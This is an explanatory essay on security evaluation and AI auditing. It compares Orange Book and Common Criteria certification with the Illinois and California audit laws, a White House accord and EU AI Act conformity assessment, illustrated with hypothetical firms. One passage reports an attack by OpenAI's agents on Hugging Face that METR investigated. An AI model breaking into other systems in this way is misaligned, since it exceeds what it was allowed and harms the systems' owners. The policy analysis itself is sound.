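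A military email system based on the Bell-LaPadula model proved almost unusable when the Naval Research Laboratory tried it out. The center had assumed that buyers would accept some inconvenience for security, but the model's controls interfered with ordinary work.

### "C2 by '92"

In the late 1980s the center turned its attention to the lower end of the scale. The 1987 C2 requirement, promoted as "C2 by '92", applied to government buyers, in the hope that vendors would follow.

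Lipner thinks the figures suggest the policy worked. Vendors completed 4 evaluations across all classes in 1991 and 6 in 1992, then 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995. More than half of the 76 evaluations came after 1992, a plausible delay for a process that took a year or longer. Agencies soon found it hard to buy a commercial operating system that had not been through a C2 evaluation.

However, the policy did not lead vendors to resume seeking higher ratings. A vendor with a C2 rating could already sell to most agencies, and a higher rating would have cost much more and brought in few extra customers. During the 1990s, no vendor began developing a new system aimed at B2 or above.

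### One certificate for several countries

Vendors also hesitated because separate national schemes could require them to have the same product evaluated twice. Governments responded with the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, under which they accept one another's certificates. Lipner reports that by 2014, 17 countries carried out evaluations and nine more accepted the results. He considers this mutual recognition the one legacy of the Orange Book that might eventually outweigh its costs, though it took about 20 years to achieve.

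A government that accepts a foreign certificate relies on a laboratory it did not choose. Laboratories therefore normally need two approvals. A national accreditation body checks the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard for the competence and impartiality of testing laboratories, and the national scheme then licenses it for Common Criteria work. Experts from other member countries periodically check how each scheme supervises its laboratories.

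Even with these checks, governments limited what they would accept. Since 2014 the arrangement has mostly covered evaluations up to EAL2 or against a protection profile that members developed together. A foreign agency can treat Halden's EAL4 firewall as if it were EAL2 and disregard the deeper examination. Shallow AI audits may also be the easiest for governments to agree to recognize, because a deep audit exposes secrets that a government may not want foreign auditors to see.

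### Illinois requires audits

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the most advanced AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed any state law regulating these companies.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company that qualifies after that date has 90 days to comply.

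The auditor determines whether the company has "substantially complied" with one section of the act, which requires the company to publish and follow a safety framework and to report on each new model. An auditor could therefore approve a company that promises very little in its framework, as in Orrin's promise that a committee will consider the classifier's performance.

The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Read literally, this could require a deeper audit, because an auditor can't tell whether "the risk is low" is misleading without examining the evidence. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a cautious auditor might not examine the evidence very closely.

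The company must give the auditor all "materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The act does not specify whether "materials" include the model itself, which the auditor would need to repeat any tests. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

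Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", but no state body confirms it in advance. The act sets no assurance level.

### California regulates the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California statutes on evaluators on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether applicants can assess an AI system's risks, employ enough experts and remain independent of the companies they assess. It must also set out how it would suspend or remove an organization, for instance over a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity.

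No developer has to hire one of these organizations. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. A developer does get one modest benefit from an audit to a standard identified under the statute, because the audit is relevant evidence, though not conclusive, if someone sues the developer over harm from its system.

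The second statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer or carry out audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. They may not audit their own work, or assign to an audit anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the past 12 months. Their reports must disclose what the auditors did not assess and any gaps in their evidence or access. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards.

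Registration is weaker than laboratory accreditation. An auditor supplies its credentials and a description of its methods, and the agency publishes them with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond. But the statute does not require the agency to test an auditor's ability to find dangerous flaws before registering the auditor.

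Illinois requires audits but does not approve the auditors. California will designate and register auditors, but frontier developers will not have to hire them. A developer could choose a California-designated organization for its Illinois audit, but the Illinois act does not require this, and the first Illinois audits may begin a year before California's register has to open.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

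On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an agreement whose formal title, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments:

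- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies being audited are to work out the standards among themselves.

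The accord had no detailed timetable at first. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that administration officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the officials' task force, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date to review compliance. Auditors may therefore start work before the minimum standards exist. They could use that month to study the company or help write the standards, but if they help write them, they will later be judging their own work.

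Two of the signatories had already promised something more demanding. Earlier in September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could notice a badly isolated test network while engineers are setting it up, whereas an annual auditor might read about it months later.

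Embedded evaluators would also depend heavily on the company they were evaluating. Even outside evaluators find this hard to avoid. When METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. That doesn't show the findings were wrong, but few non-profits can refuse help on this scale and still do the work.

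The Orange Book's evaluators also worked closely with vendors but were paid by the government. AI developers could similarly give embedded evaluators full access while an independent fund covered the evaluators' salaries and computing costs.

### An auditor of auditors

Most of the roles in the older system now have at least a partial counterpart in the United States:

| Role | Trusted systems | Frontier AI in the US, December 2026 |
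|---|---|---|
| Creating demand | Policy that bound government buyers | Illinois act from 2028, voluntary accord |
| Approving evaluators | Accreditation bodies and national schemes | California, with criteria due by 2028 and a register by 2029 |
| Reviewing each evaluation | National schemes | No public body has this duty |
| Accepting results from elsewhere | Members of the Recognition Arrangement | Illinois, if a federal regime is at least equivalent |

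The lack of a reviewer is the most serious gap, because outsiders can't judge an audit from a redacted report. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also want accreditation to have tiers and specialities, since someone good at testing models for cyberattack skills may know little about corporate governance.

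A body of this kind could begin by reviewing every audit instead of a sample, reading each unredacted report and repeating some of the tests. Only a few companies are large frontier developers, and the National Computer Security Center completed 17 evaluations in its busiest year. The body would need the legal power to see the unredacted reports, and California and Illinois have not given that power to anyone outside the audit.

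Double evaluation could also return. A developer may soon need one audit for Illinois and another under the accord, and the EU designates its own notified bodies. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept existing audits where practicable. The Illinois act lets a developer comply through a designated federal regime, but only if that regime requires equivalent independent audits. It has no similar provision for other states' audits, although the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois share nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed these laws as the basis for a de facto national standard.

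### Buyers or a legal duty?

Lipner concludes that government was too small a market to fundamentally change how vendors built products. If this is still true, requiring audits in government contracts would do little to change AI.

A simple calculation shows when the argument holds. Suppose a company makes an annual profit P on a product, and a share g of that profit comes from agencies that require a certificate. Evaluation costs a fee F, and the delay to new releases costs a share d of the profit. The company gains from evaluation if

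g × P > F + d × P, or g > F/P + d

Say Orrin makes $200 million a year in profit from Mason, evaluation costs $1 million, and the delay costs 3% of profit. Agencies have to provide more than 3.5% of the profit to make evaluation worthwhile. If Orrin's profit grows tenfold, the fee hardly matters, but the threshold falls only to 3.05% because the cost of delay grows with profit. If evaluators can work without holding up releases, agencies need to provide only a little more than 0.5% of Orrin's original profit.

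The Orange Book's C2 level required modest changes to standard products, and government purchases were enough to justify the cost. Levels B2 and above often required a redesign, which cost more than government purchases could justify. A procurement rule for AI could therefore work if it requires something developers can add cheaply, such as a secure log or an outside check of existing tests. A company is less likely to redesign its main model to meet such a rule.

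Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits in procurement, with the strictest requirements for fields such as health and defence. They also recommend that governments settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and that agencies buy from frontier developers only if their insurance explicitly covers those risks. An insurer that expected to pay for failures could then demand an audit even from a developer with no government customers. But the losses from a catastrophe could easily exceed any policy's limit.

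Private buyers are unlikely to create enough demand for certificates that cover the worst dangers. A bank that uses Mason has good reason to pay for evidence that the agent won't leak the bank's code. It gains almost nothing from evidence that Mason refuses to help a stranger make malicious software, because the harm would fall on other people. The customers who turned down mandatory access control did so even though they bore some of the risk themselves.

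The strongest reply to Lipner's argument is that a legal duty applies to developers whatever their customers want. The Illinois act would cover a large frontier developer even if it had no government contracts. The act's annual audit also need not delay releases, so d could be close to zero.

The audit duty still depends on enforcement. In Illinois, only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue. A fine that small would not by itself force a company to accept an expensive audit, but most companies would probably comply because refusing would look bad and penalties for repeated violations could add up.

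The law also can't make a developer want a thorough audit. Vendors under "C2 by '92" mostly stopped at the class the policy specified. The Illinois act specifies no level and instead refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which are not yet detailed enough for frontier AI. A developer could reasonably choose the lightest audit a court would accept.

Illinois could amend the act to require a particular AI Assurance Level, as the Defense Department once required particular classes. It would first have to check that enough auditors could work at that level. If only two firms could, developers would face long waits or pressure the state to approve weaker auditors. It would be safer to start with a level that existing auditors can deliver and publish the dates on which the required level will rise, so that new firms have a reason to hire and train people before each increase.

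## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act mostly regulates individual systems and requires checks before a company sells them, whereas the Illinois act will make developers hire an auditor once a year. The provider of a "high-risk" system (the company that markets it under its own name) must first complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed parts of this procedure and postponed the duties on high-risk systems. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm COBALT.

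### Risk categories and dates

The Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. For some other systems, it requires only disclosure. Chatbot users, for instance, must be told that they are dealing with an AI. The law firm CMS gives spam filters and AI-enabled video games as examples of systems that the Act leaves unregulated.

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or lift, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires a third party to assess the product. Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A provider may claim an exemption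 for an Annex III system if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must record its reasons and register the system. Systems that profile people are not eligible.

The categories are danger levels, but they depend on the provider's intended use of the system, whereas developers' capability thresholds depend on what a model can do. Orrin's coding agent, Mason, is outside Annex III's eight areas, so it is not high-risk under that annex even if its model could plan a serious cyberattack. The Act covers that danger in separate rules on general-purpose models.

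After the Omnibus, the main dates are these:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models, and rules for designating notified bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex III |
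| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The articles on conformity assessment began to apply in August 2026, but they have little practical effect until the classification rules and requirements also apply.

Older systems outside the public sector may never need an assessment. According to the European Parliament and Council, a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date can keep selling units of the same type and model without certification, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company could therefore rush to sell a first unit in November 2027 and then avoid improving the design.

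### What a high-risk system must satisfy

Articles 9 to 15 set seven requirements:

- **Risk management (Article 9):** the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
- **Data (Article 10):** the data used for training and testing must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must look for biases in it.
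- **Technical documentation (Article 11):** the provider describes the system in enough detail for an authority to assess it.
- **Logs (Article 12):** the system records events automatically.
- **Instructions (Article 13):** customers receive information about the system's purpose, accuracy and limits.
- **Human oversight (Article 14):** people must be able to understand the system's output, override it and stop the system.
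- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15):** the system must achieve an "appropriate" level of each.

Article 17 also requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product. None of these articles sets a minimum score. Like parts of the Orange Book, they are broadly worded, and people will probably argue about words like "appropriate" as vendors and evaluators once argued about "named objects".

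### Internal control or a notified body

Under internal control, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside party. Annex VI, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, requires the provider to verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and to examine its technical documentation against the seven requirements. The provider also checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the product after sale match the documentation.

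The other procedure involves a notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU state. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation for the particular system. It can obtain full access to the training and test data where it needs them. It may demand more evidence or tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it.

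Access to the trained model is harder to get. The notified body must first exhaust all other reasonable means of checking conformity and then make a reasoned request. A Common Criteria laboratory, by contrast, has the product to test at every assurance level.

When applying, the provider must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. Article 45 also requires notified bodies to tell one another about certificates they have refused. These rules make it harder for a provider to try one assessor after another until it finds a lenient one, though it can still start with the one reputed to be the most lenient.

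The route depends on the system, as the European Commission's *Article 43* and the Omnibus set out:

| High-risk system | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards applied in full | The provider chooses internal control or a notified body |
| Biometrics, with standards missing or applied only in part | Notified body |
| The other seven areas of Annex III | Internal control |
| Products under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I | The procedure in the product's own safety law, with the AI Act's requirements added |

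If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

The Omnibus also made the Commission's AI Office responsible for assessing most high-risk systems that need a third-party assessment and that providers have built on their own general-purpose models. The AI Office must delegate this work to notified bodies. The provider pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the delegation if the work is inadequate. This partly separates choosing the assessor from paying it, which few Common Criteria schemes have done.

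For now, notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in those products. The version of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives these bodies until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence otherwise. If no organisation produces a suitable standard, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same effect.

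CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards for the AI Act and missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council still gave delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities as the reason for postponing the high-risk requirements.

The drafts show how the standards might make the Act's general wording more specific. *prEN 18286*, a draft on quality management published by the Greek standards body ELOT, interprets quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements on providers. Another draft, prEN 18285, covers conformity assessment itself. According to VDE, a German technical association, it lists the types of evidence needed for each requirement and sets out stages for the notified body's work. It could guide notified bodies under the Act as the Common Evaluation Methodology guides evaluators under the Common Criteria.

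For biometric systems, finished standards will also reduce outside checking. A provider has to use a notified body while standards are missing, but may assess itself once they exist and it applies them in full. The legislators evidently thought a detailed standard could replace some of an assessor's work, although having a standard does not ensure that a provider has applied it correctly.

Under Article 42(2), a high-risk system is also presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirement if it has a certificate from a scheme under the EU Cybersecurity Act. The Official Journal must list the scheme, and the presumption applies only as far as the certificate covers the requirement. Suppose Halden has such a certificate for the software in a face-recognition camera, covering its login, encryption and updates. Article 15 also requires protection against inputs designed to cause a model to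 make errors, such as patterned glasses that cause the camera to identify the wearer as someone else. If the certificate does not cover such attacks, Halden has to show by other means that the camera resists them.

Article 42(2) does not require a particular assurance level, so even a manufacturer's own statement of conformity at the "basic" level can qualify. The Omnibus added a similar rule for products that meet the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act.

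### Expiry and substantial modification

Under Article 44, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for an Annex I product. The notified body can renew it after a reassessment. A provider that uses internal control has no certificate to renew and only has to keep its declaration of conformity up to date.

A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. The Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change made after the system reaches the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the seven requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

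Planned changes do not require a new conformity assessment. Article 43(4) confirms this for systems that continue to learn after sale, provided that the technical documentation describes the changes in advance. A provider can therefore have a year of monthly retraining assessed at once, which partly solves the problem that slow evaluations cause for fast-changing products.

The rule works only if the plan is specific. An assessor can check a plan such as "We will retrain the model each month on new data, and release it only if its error rate stays below 2%", whereas "We will improve the model as technology advances" would exempt almost any change. A competent notified body would reject the second plan, but under internal control the provider approves its own plan.

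The provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, including smaller ones, and the notified body decides whether to start a new assessment or issue a supplement to the certificate. This resembles assurance continuity under the Common Criteria. Notified bodies also periodically audit the quality management system and may retest certified systems during these audits.

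### Example: a tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose Orrin builds a tool called Joiner on its own general-purpose model. Joiner reads job applications and ranks the candidates, and Orrin wants to sell it in the EU from January 2028. Annex III lists filtering applications and evaluating candidates among its employment uses, so Joiner is high-risk. Orrin cannot use the exemption for minor tasks because Joiner profiles people.

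Orrin sets up its quality management system and begins testing Joiner. Among equally qualified applicants, Joiner shortlists 30% of the men and 24% of the women. Orrin traces the gap to old hiring records in the training data and rebalances them, which raises the women's rate to 28% and leaves the men's at 30%. The Act does not specify how large a gap is acceptable, so Orrin decides that the remaining gap is acceptable and records its reasons.

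Orrin then finishes the technical documentation, adds a screen on which recruiters can see and override each ranking, and carries out the three checks in Annex VI. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, attaches the CE marking, and registers Joiner in a public EU database. It can now start selling Joiner, though nobody outside the company has tested it or read the full documentation. Because Orrin made both the system and the model, the AI Office supervises Joiner and may demand the documents later.

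### Example: face recognition at a casino

Halden wants to sell casinos a camera system that recognises people who have asked to be barred from gambling. The system compares the face of everyone who walks in with a list. This is remote biometric identification, which is in the first area of Annex III. The Act bans most real-time use of such systems by police in public places, but this ban does not apply to a casino's own use. Data protection law might still forbid that use, so Halden checks that law first.

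If no harmonised standard is available, Halden must use a notified body designated for the relevant kind of work. The Omnibus introduced codes to specify these designations, including AIB 0201 for remote biometric identification and AIH 0204 for systems that process images and video.

Halden's tests show that the system wrongly matches one visitor in 1,000. The notified body notices that Halden took all the test pictures in daylight, although casino entrances are often dim. It asks for more tests, finds them inadequate and runs its own. Halden improves the system until its false match rate in dim light is also one in 1,000.

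At a casino with 10,000 visitors a day, that still means about ten false alarms. If two barred gamblers also arrive and the cameras recognise both, only two of the day's twelve alerts are correct. This makes Article 14 important, because it requires two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some public authorities. Halden has to design the system so that casino staff can do this.

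The notified body approves the quality management system and issues a certificate for the technical documentation. Halden signs its declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking with the notified body's number and registers the system. If Halden replaces the recognition model two years later, it must tell the notified body first.

### General-purpose models

The Act regulates general-purpose models, such as the one behind Mason, separately. Their providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

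Providers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties. They must run evaluations that include adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Illinois act. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

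Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, providers define measurable risk tiers, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and decide in advance how much risk they will accept. The tiers describe how dangerous a model is, and each company writes its own. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases, but makes an exception for a provider that has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The European Parliament and Council state that codes of practice do not give a presumption of conformity, although providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

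The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

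A Commission evaluation could be deeper than any assessment under Annex VII, since the Commission may request access to the model and its source code without first exhausting every other option. But it is an investigation into one provider's compliance and gives the provider no certificate or assurance level, so a buyer cannot tell a model the Commission has found compliant from one it has never examined.

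### Does the Act have a scale of assurance?

The two systems differ on most of the questions that matter to a buyer:

| | Common Criteria | High-risk systems under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the scheme grades | How deeply evaluators examined the product | How dangerous the intended use is |
| Who writes the criteria | The vendor, or the authors of a shared protection profile | Legislators in general terms, then standards bodies in detail |
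| Who checks | An accredited laboratory, with review by a national scheme | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body |
| What happens on change | The certificate covers one version, and the scheme decides whether it carries over | A new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider planned the change |

The AI Act is stronger than the Common Criteria on the second question. Orrin cannot drop bias or human oversight from Joiner's assessment the way it dropped the sandbox from Mason's security target, because the law fixes the requirements for every high-risk system. But Orrin decides what Joiner is for, and can limit the assessment somewhat by defining that purpose narrowly.

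The Act is often said to grade obligations by risk but to have no scale of assurance. Internal control and assessment by a notified body differ greatly in depth and could be counted as two levels, but the choice between them does not consistently follow the danger. A tool that helps an official assess asylum claims goes through internal control, while one that guesses customers' emotions from their faces may need a notified body. For biometric systems, the choice also depends on whether the relevant standards are ready. A notified body can examine only documents, run its own tests or inspect the model, and the Act does not define grades from which a buyer could learn which of these it did.

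Product law is a better counterexample. EU rules sort medical devices into classes, and notified bodies scrutinize manufacturers of higher-class devices more closely. An AI system in such a device goes through the same graded procedure. The claim is therefore right about Annex III and general-purpose models, but too broad for Annex I.

The Commission could also introduce grades without a new law. Article 43(6) allows it to extend Annex VII, "or parts thereof", to the other seven areas of Annex III. For example, it could require outside review of the documents for hiring tools and outside testing for tools that assess asylum claims. It must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

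### Should providers assess themselves?

Critics of internal control point out that it lets the company with most to gain from a favourable result assess its own system. Self-assessment has a poor record elsewhere, as the US Defense Department found when it checked contractors who had attested to their own cybersecurity. Harm from high-risk AI can also be harder to notice than an injury from a faulty lift. A woman whom Joiner ranks too low learns only that she did not get the job. The Act lets her complain to an authority and obtain an explanation of some decisions, but she first has to suspect that something went wrong.

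Defenders of self-assessment reply that there are too few competent assessors. The Act's preamble argues that because certifiers' experience is mostly in product safety, the law should limit third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase". If every hiring tool needed a notified body, providers might wait years or receive shallow reviews from people who had never tested one. EU law has long let manufacturers assess many ordinary products themselves. Internal control is also quick to repeat, so a provider can reassess a system as soon as it changes.

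Self-assessment also leaves evidence. Orrin has to write down its decision about the gap between men and women, and an inspector can later ask how it reached it. The AI Office can enter premises and copy records. According to Eduverse, most breaches by providers carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

How well the fines deter companies depends on how often authorities check. Suppose a company with a turnover of €1 billion can save €500,000 by skimping on its assessment. Its maximum fine is €30 million, so a 1.7% chance of being caught and fined that amount would cancel the saving. If the usual fine is a tenth of the maximum, the chance has to be about 17%, which means authorities would have to examine roughly one in six such systems and notice the problem each time.

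That is a lot of inspections for authorities that many countries were late to set up. The case for internal control is therefore strongest in the first few years, while notified bodies gain experience, and it weakens if inspections stay rare. Authorities could test it cheaply by randomly choosing some self-assessed systems each year and putting them through the full Annex VII examination. The Commission would have good grounds for keeping internal control if most passed, and would know which of the seven areas to move to notified bodies first if many failed.
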